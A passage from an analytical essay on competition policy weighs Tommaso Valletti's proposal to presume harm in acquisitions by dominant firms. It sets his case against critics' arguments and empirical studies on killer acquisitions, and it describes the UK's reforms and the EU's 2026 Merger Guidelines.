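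The Commission's record suggests that even an ordinary standard can be very hard to meet. Its existing test for efficiencies also requires benefits that reach consumers, depend on the merger and can be verified. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness* (2026), the Commission has never formally cleared a merger on the grounds that such benefits outweighed the harm it had found. An authority that applied Valletti's rule as strictly would block nearly every deal the rule covered, including some good ones.

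### Facebook/WhatsApp under the rule

Valletti is confident that his rule would have stopped Facebook from buying WhatsApp. He told The Capitol Forum that the authority would have started with Facebook's dominance of social networks. He says the company was telling investors as early as 2013 that it had 90 to 95% of the advertising on American social networks. The authority would then have considered the enormous price and WhatsApp's hundreds of millions of users. Together, these facts would have led officials to Facebook's internal documents, including the Onavo data on WhatsApp's success.

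Facebook would have had to explain why it needed WhatsApp when it already had Messenger. It could have argued that Messenger was falling behind and that it could not build anything as good. But admitting that WhatsApp was beating Messenger would have made the two look like close rivals. Facebook would also have had to show what users gained from the purchase that a contract between the companies could not have given them.

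Whether the rule would have applied depends on the threshold. Facebook's worldwide revenue in 2013 was about $7.9 billion, or roughly €6 billion. That is less than the Digital Markets Act requires in the EU alone, so Facebook could have met the Act's threshold only through its market value. When it agreed to buy Instagram in April 2012, it had not yet gone public, and its revenue for the previous year was $3.7 billion. A threshold designed for today's largest companies could easily exclude a future one while it is buying its most important rivals.

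Valletti also expects the rule to bring out information that firms now hide, because they would need evidence to get a deal through. This is only partly convincing, since a buyer that bears the burden of proof has good reason to produce documents that help its case but none to volunteer those that hurt it. The authority would still have to demand internal documents and check them.

### Why he wants new laws and simpler economics

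Authorities can introduce weaker presumptions without new legislation by changing their merger guidelines, the documents that explain how they assess deals. The American authorities did so in 2023. Under their guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points to the HHI and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market.

Lancieri and Valletti welcomed the change but consider guidelines a poor substitute for a law. A new government can replace them quickly, and American merger policy became much more lenient after the 1970s largely through changes to guidelines. The 2023 presumption also depends on market shares, and the market must be defined for each deal, so firms still have a reason to hire consultants to argue about its boundaries.

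The first objection also applies to the EU's new Merger Guidelines. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026), the Commission adopted them on 7 December 2026 to replace its 2004 and 2008 guidelines, and they apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027. Valletti's research played a small part in the consultation, as a response published as ARTICLE 19's *DMWs Contribution to Merger Guidelines Review Public Consultation* (2025) cites his study with Koltay and Lorincz.

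According to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), the European Commission's draft of April 2026 aimed, among other things, to tighten the rules for acquisitions by dominant companies and to be more open to efficiencies. A&O Shearman (2026) explains that the draft applied the same "more likely than not" standard to benefits as to harms. Valletti would ask for stronger proof of benefits the larger the buyer is.

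Another option is to keep the current burden of proof and use better economics. The usual test, often called the consumer welfare standard, is whether a merger would hurt consumers, and in practice it focuses on prices. In theory, economists could extend it to innovation, privacy or wages, and Valletti once favoured doing so. He told The Capitol Forum that he changed his mind after his team's work on innovation in the agrochemical mergers met so much resistance. Each new element gives consultants another assumption to attack and makes the models harder for judges to follow.

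Valletti's proposed rule uses economics mainly to decide in advance which firms to distrust. But a buyer would still need forecasts of prices, investment and innovation to prove the three things the rule requires. Consultants would write many of these forecasts, as Valletti expects, though he thinks this work would be more useful than what they do now.

### Reporting more deals

Lowering notification thresholds is a separate reform from shifting the burden of proof. An authority that bore the burden could examine every merger in Europe and still have to clear most of the doubtful ones.

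Lancieri and Valletti want both reforms. By the figures they cite, the United States had about 345,000 mergers and acquisitions over two decades. Firms notified the American authorities of 31,500, the authorities examined about 970 closely, and about 300 were blocked or abandoned. Valletti told Shaxson that Europe has about 15,000 mergers a year, most of them tiny, and that the Commission is notified of about 400, or less than 3%.

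Overworked authorities have often raised their reporting thresholds to reduce the number of cases, which the 2023 article compares to sweeping dirt under the carpet. Lancieri and Valletti propose that firms covered by the presumption report all their deals. The time this presumption saved on market definition would let the authority lower the thresholds for all other firms. Those firms' deals would stay under the current burden of proof, with an exemption for very small deals.

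They give no estimate of the savings. The five companies in Valletti's count made 1,000 acquisitions in 20 years, or about 50 a year, so the extra reporting for them would be manageable. A list that included every large firm in Europe would produce many more reports. The plan therefore depends on how many deals the presumption would deter, and Valletti expects it would stop firms from attempting many of them.

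### Blocking a deal when harm is unlikely but large

A third reform would change the standard for blocking a deal. The 2019 Furman review, written for the UK government by a panel led by the American economist Jason Furman, proposed a "balance of harms" test. The test would let the CMA consider how large a harm might be as well as how likely it is.

Suppose a platform wants to buy a young rival. There is a 30% chance that the rival would have become a major competitor, in which case the purchase costs consumers €10 billion. There is a 70% chance that it would have stayed small, in which case the purchase improves the platform's product and consumers gain €1 billion. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the authority must clear the deal because harm is only 30% likely. But the expected loss is €3 billion and the expected gain is €0.7 billion, so consumers lose €2.3 billion on average.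 With these amounts, blocking the deal is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 9%.

Reversing the burden of proof might not stop this deal. The platform could truthfully say that consumers would probably gain, which might be enough under a "more likely than not" standard. Valletti's rule would stop the deal only if the authority demanded stronger proof from such a large buyer, weighed the size of the possible loss, or found that the platform could have improved its product without the purchase.

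The Furman balance-of-harms test can also favour a merger. If a deal has a 60% chance of costing consumers €1 billion and a 40% chance of bringing them €5 billion, the test supports clearing it, although the current standard supports blocking it.

Valletti's proposal does not include this test, but his reasoning is similar. He told Shaxson that policymakers must act in limited time and take risks, and that waiting for final proof that masks work against Covid-19 might mean acting too late. He also rejects the old view that allowing a bad merger is less harmful than blocking a good one because new rivals will soon undo the damage. In 2023 he praised the CMA for trying to look ten years ahead in Microsoft/Activision despite the uncertainty.

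These numbers are hard to estimate in practice. In the first example, the deal should be blocked if the chance of harm is 30% and cleared if it is 5%, and consultants could argue for either figure. Valletti's presumption avoids most of that argument because the judgement is made once, for a whole class of buyers. The drawback is that their harmless and harmful deals are treated alike at the start.

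## The case for the current standards, and the evidence on both sides

Most of Valletti's critics object to that drawback. They think an authority should need evidence against a particular deal to stop it. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research centre, argued this at length in its comments on the Commission's draft Merger Guidelines of April 2026. The European Round Table for Industry (ERT, 2026), which represents the heads of large European companies, also responded to the draft. Some law firms, economic consultants and academics share at least part of this view.

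Several of these critics have money at stake. ERT's members run companies that buy other companies, and merging firms pay the lawyers and consultants, although stricter rules might bring these advisers more work. Still, the critics' arguments are better than Valletti implies in his remarks about consultants.

### Few prohibitions do not prove harm

ICLE believes that most mergers are harmless or beneficial, and it calls the evidence on killer acquisitions "thin and industry-specific". The number of prohibitions can't show whether ICLE is right, so one has to look at what happened after the deals.

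Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 companies that GAFAM bought between 2015 and 2017. In about 60% of cases the buyer discontinued the product under its original name, but Gautier and Lamesch concluded that the buyers mostly wanted the technology or the staff. They found only one deal that might have been a killer acquisition. Marc Ivaldi, Nicolas Petit and Selçukhan Ünekbaş studied digital mergers that the Commission had reviewed, and they also found little support for the killer acquisition theory.

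Both studies cover technology, which makes them more relevant here than most of the literature, but the deals that reach the Commission are a small and unusual minority. A buyer can also remove a rival without closing its product. Instagram and WhatsApp, for example, grew enormously under Facebook, so neither was a killer acquisition, but Valletti objects that they stopped being independent.

The studies that support Valletti find clearer harm, but mostly outside technology. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed drug projects and found that buyers were less likely to develop an acquired drug if it overlapped with one of their own. They estimated that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. These deals were unusually common just below the size at which firms had to notify the American authorities. Researchers can see when a drug project stops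 because it goes through recorded stages of development, but software development has no comparable record.

In 2001 the United States raised its merger notification threshold to $50 million across all industries. Thomas Wollmann found that mergers between competitors then became more common among the deals that firms no longer had to report. This is good evidence that review deters some mergers. It supports Valletti's call for lower thresholds but has no bearing on who should carry the burden of proof.

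Valletti also cites Annika Stöhr's 2024 meta-study, in which prices rose in 52% of cases. Economists tend to study mergers that looked worrying from the start and for which they can get price data, so the share is probably lower for mergers in general. The figure is also of little use for assessing services that are free to users.

The Commission published a much larger study in September 2026. Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs linked the firms in its merger files to patent records and company accounts. According to the European Commission, they compared merging firms and their rivals with matched control groups. *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026) reports the results for almost 4,000 mergers that the Commission cleared since 1990. Over the five years after a merger, the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, fell by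 about 18%. Average markups, the amount firms charge above their costs, rose by about 3 to 5%. Both results apply to the merging firms and their rivals.

Barbini and Renié write for BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and use the study to argue that merger control has been too lenient. The rise in markups is hard for defenders of the current standards to explain. If mergers mainly cut the merging firms' costs, their rivals should come under pressure and earn less, but the rivals' markups rose too. The fall in patents is more ambiguous, because firms may merge when innovation in their industry is already slowing, and a control group can't fully rule that out. The results are also averages across all industries. They don't show that Big Tech's purchases did harm, or that the Commission cleared the harmful mergers because it carried the burden of proof.

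Martinez Cillero, Napolitano and colleagues (2026), at the Commission's research centre, provide evidence closer to the technology industry in *M&As, Innovation and Market Power*. They found that acquisitions involving technology raised the buyer's market power by about 2% more than other acquisitions did. The effect was stronger among the top spenders on research, American buyers and high-tech manufacturers. It seemed to come mainly from control over existing patents, which makes it harder for competitors to catch up. They suggest a milder remedy than Valletti's, in which authorities could deal with the patents separately and let the rest of the acquisition go ahead.

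### Presumptions stop harmless deals

An authority can err by blocking a harmless merger (a false positive) or clearing a harmful one (a false negative). ICLE argues that because most mergers are harmless, a rule that presumes harm will block many good deals for each bad one it stops. ICLE therefore wants measures such as market shares to remain "soft screens" that never shift the burden of proof.

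Wohlleben and Bernardini (2025), in *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*, estimated how often such mistakes would happen under the American rules. They work for the consultancies Bates White and AlixPartners. They simulated 30,000 markets with four to nine firms each, using data on the Commission's merger cases to make the firms' sizes realistic. In each market, two randomly chosen firms merged and cut their marginal costs by 0 to 5%. They then used a standard model of price competition to calculate how the merger changed the market's average price.

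Wohlleben and Bernardini counted a false positive when a rule flagged a merger that lowered prices, and a false negative when it missed one that raised them by at least 2%. They compared the 2023 presumption with the looser one from 2010, which applied if a merger added at least 200 points to the HHI and left it at 2,500 or more. They also tried a rule based only on the increase in the HHI.

| Rule | Share of all mergers flagged | Share of price-lowering mergers flagged | Share of harmful mergers missed |
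|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 Guidelines | 38.5% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| 2023 Guidelines | 77.7% | 53.1% | 0.03% |
| HHI increase above 200 | 58.2% | 32.8% | 0% |

The 2023 presumption missed almost no harmful mergers, but it flagged more than half of the mergers that were good for consumers. The mergers that only the 2023 version flagged raised prices by 1 to 2% on average. Wohlleben and Bernardini report the same pattern under other assumptions about how firms compete.

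The 53.1% is a share of the price-lowering mergers, not of the flagged ones. At least two thirds of the mergers that the 2023 presumption flagged did not lower prices, though many raised them only slightly. The presumption left 22.3% of all mergers unflagged, including 46.9% of the price-lowering ones, so price-lowering mergers made up at most 48% of the total (22.3 divided by 46.9). The presumption flagged 53.1% of these, or at most 25% of all mergers, while it flagged 77.7% of all mergers.

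The third rule flagged fewer good mergers than the 2023 presumption and missed no harmful ones. This result fits Valletti's argument less well, because he and Lancieri want to rely on the level of the HHI, but in this simulation the increase in the HHI was the better guide.

Valletti's rule would probably produce more false positives than the American one. Every simulated merger was between rivals, but his rule would also cover a large firm's purchases in unrelated markets, where harmless deals are likely to be more common. Each false positive would also be more serious, because the American authorities can clear a flagged merger after examining it, while under Valletti's rule they would have to block it unless the buyer proved its benefits. On the other hand, the simulation measures only prices, so it leaves out the loss of innovation that worries Valletti most.

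Maggiolino (2026), in *Winning the Next Round*, questions whether merger control should try to stop the winner of one round of innovation from having an advantage in the next. The article responds to the concern in the Commission's draft about mergers that concentrate "innovation capabilities". Maggiolino compares this concern with the salary cap in American basketball, which limits spending on players to keep teams evenly matched. A league may want evenly matched teams, but Maggiolino argues that merger control cannot make this an aim in itself, because combining capabilities can also produce more innovation, and that concentration of capabilities should matter only if it weakens rivalry in innovation. A presumption based on a buyer's size would apply whether or not there was any such rivalry.

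How much false positives matter depends on the size of the mistakes as well as their number. Suppose large firms plan 100 acquisitions, of which 95 would each bring consumers €10 million and five would each cost them €500 million. Blocking all 100 would lose €950 million in benefits but avoid €2.5 billion in harm. If the five bad deals would cost only €100 million each, blocking everything would leave consumers worse off. Valletti's case depends on his belief that a few deals do enormous and lasting damage. Such damage is plausible for Facebook/WhatsApp, but nobody has measured it. ICLE adds that an unpredictable regime discourages good deals as well as bad ones, and the good deals that firms never attempt don't appear in any statistics.

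### Start-ups need buyers

Founders and investors usually make their money from a start-up by selling it or listing it on a stock exchange, and sales are much more common. ICLE calls acquisition "a primary route to exit" and a central incentive to innovate and attract venture capital. If the richest buyers can no longer bid, investors may put less money into start-ups.

Valletti replies that start-ups could still sell to companies his rule doesn't cover. That would reduce the loss to founders and investors, but the price would often be lower. Suppose a platform would pay up to €300 million for a start-up, a second company up to €200 million and a third up to €120 million. In an auction, the platform would win at just over €200 million. Without the platform, the second company would win at just over €120 million, so the founders and investors would lose about €80 million. Investors will take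 such losses into account when they decide what to fund. But part of what a platform is willing to pay may be for getting rid of a competitor, and the public has no interest in preserving that reward.

Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales describe how acquisitions can also reduce investment. Early users may not switch to a new app if they expect a platform to buy it and absorb its features. The app then grows more slowly and is worth less to investors. This produces a "kill zone" around the platform in which few investors want to fund start-ups. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales examined nine software acquisitions by Google and Facebook, each for more than $500 million. In the three years after such a deal, venture capital investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40% relative to the rest of the software industry.

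Nine deals is a small sample, and investment may have fallen because the best ideas in those areas were already taken. Other studies have produced conflicting results. Heli Koski, Otto Kässi and Fabian Braesemann found that purchases by tech giants reduced both the entry of new firms and their funding. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer examined several hundred Big Tech acquisitions and found that venture capital funding in the same segments rose temporarily afterwards. None of these studies can show what would happen if the largest platforms stopped buying start-ups altogether, because that has never happened.

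One of ICLE's examples supports Valletti's argument. ICLE defends the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic because they give AI start-ups capital, computing power and distribution while leaving them autonomous. It notes that competition authorities have found only theoretical concerns about such partnerships. If a large firm and a start-up can get so much from a contract, the start-up has less need to sell itself. This is Valletti's point when he asks buyers to prove that no less restrictive route exists. However, a partnership doesn't pay off founders and early investors the way a sale does.

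### Equal proof and legal certainty

EU law requires the Commission to meet the same standard of proof whether it clears or prohibits a deal, as the Court of Justice confirmed in CK Telecoms. ICLE wants to apply this symmetry to efficiencies, so that if the Commission can rely on a forecast of harm several years away, the firms can rely on a benefit just as distant.

Reversing the burden of proof would not by itself break this symmetry, because the standard could stay at "more likely than not" for both sides. The EU already uses rebuttable presumptions to designate gatekeepers. But Lancieri and Valletti also want larger buyers to provide more convincing proof, which would conflict with equal standards. Both changes would probably require amending the EU Merger Regulation. Part of the regulation's legal basis in the EU treaties requires unanimity, so a single member state could veto the amendment.

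Firms also want to know in advance which deals they can complete. ICLE considers predictable merger review one of Europe's main attractions for investors. It complains that the April draft gave the Commission too many goals, including secure supply chains, sustainability, defence readiness and media plurality. It also objects to theories of harm that depend on predictions about distant markets.

Valletti's rule would be more predictable in that a company would know in advance whether it had to justify its acquisitions, but the company would still not know how much proof would be enough.

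Call-in powers are harder to reconcile with legal certainty. In a joint statement, the European Commission and the national authorities defend these powers as proportionate and set out principles to make their use more predictable.

### What the UK and the EU chose

The UK considered a milder reform than Valletti's. In July 2021 the government proposed a lower standard of proof for mergers by firms with strategic market status. The CMA could have blocked such a merger on a "realistic prospect" of harm, the same test it uses to refer a deal to phase 2. The burden of proof would have stayed with the CMA.

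Critics warned that the change would stop harmless deals and discourage investment in start-ups. The government dropped the change in May 2022 but kept its plan to make these firms report their larger deals. That requirement became law in 2024.

The EU's new Merger Guidelines, adopted on 7 December 2026, are harder to classify. The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) presented them as a loosening, while another article in the same newspaper that day stressed killer acquisitions and threats from market power, and both descriptions are accurate. Germany and France had pushed for changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the Guidelines would help European companies reach the scale they need. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera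 warned that they were not a "blank cheque" for creating oligopolies or monopolies, as El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026) reports.

EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) lists seven main changes, none of which is a presumption against large buyers. The April draft had left the burden of proof with the Commission and treated market shares and concentration as first indicators, neither decisive. ICLE asked the Commission to keep that approach. Guidelines could not have gone as far as Valletti wants anyway, because the Merger Regulation and case law set the burden of proof.

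Valletti gets more of what he wants on killer acquisitions, which the Guidelines cover for the first time. In the April draft, the Commission's concerns about innovation included the risk that a buyer would stop or delay a research project that overlapped with its own. The Guidelines explain how the Commission assesses deals but do not change which deals reach it.

For deals that do reach the Commission, the Guidelines introduce an "innovation shield". It is meant to reassure firms whose mergers involve research projects or innovative start-ups and raise no competition problem. The Commission's April draft contained these conditions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines*:

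- If a research project overlaps with an existing market, the firms' combined share may not exceed 40%, and at least three independent competitors with comparable projects must remain.
- If two research projects overlap, at least three independent competing innovators must remain.
- If the firms have overlapping innovation capabilities, their combined share of the relevant field may not exceed 25%.
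- If the target is a start-up, the buyer may be neither the largest firm in the relevant market nor a gatekeeper.

Skadden's *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026) adds that the draft excluded gatekeepers from safe harbours such as the shield. This is a weak form of Valletti's idea of treating certain firms differently whatever they buy. Gatekeepers would lose an easier route to clearance, but the Commission would still have to prove harm to block their deals.

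For other buyers, the draft's start-up condition raises the old problem of how to define the market. In 2012 Facebook was not a designated gatekeeper, and it was not the largest firm in photo apps, the market in which the OFT assessed its purchase of Instagram. That purchase could therefore have qualified for the shield.

The Commission moved towards the defenders' position on efficiencies. The Guidelines explain in detail how firms can prove benefits, including gains from innovation and investment that take longer to appear. ICLE had welcomed this shift in the draft.

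A recent case suggests the change may be modest in practice. Airbus and Air France planned a joint venture to maintain components for the Airbus A350, and they claimed efficiencies early in the review. The Commission found it plausible that the venture would produce savings that would benefit customers and could not be achieved without the deal. It could not verify the savings in the first phase, but it cleared the venture without conditions.
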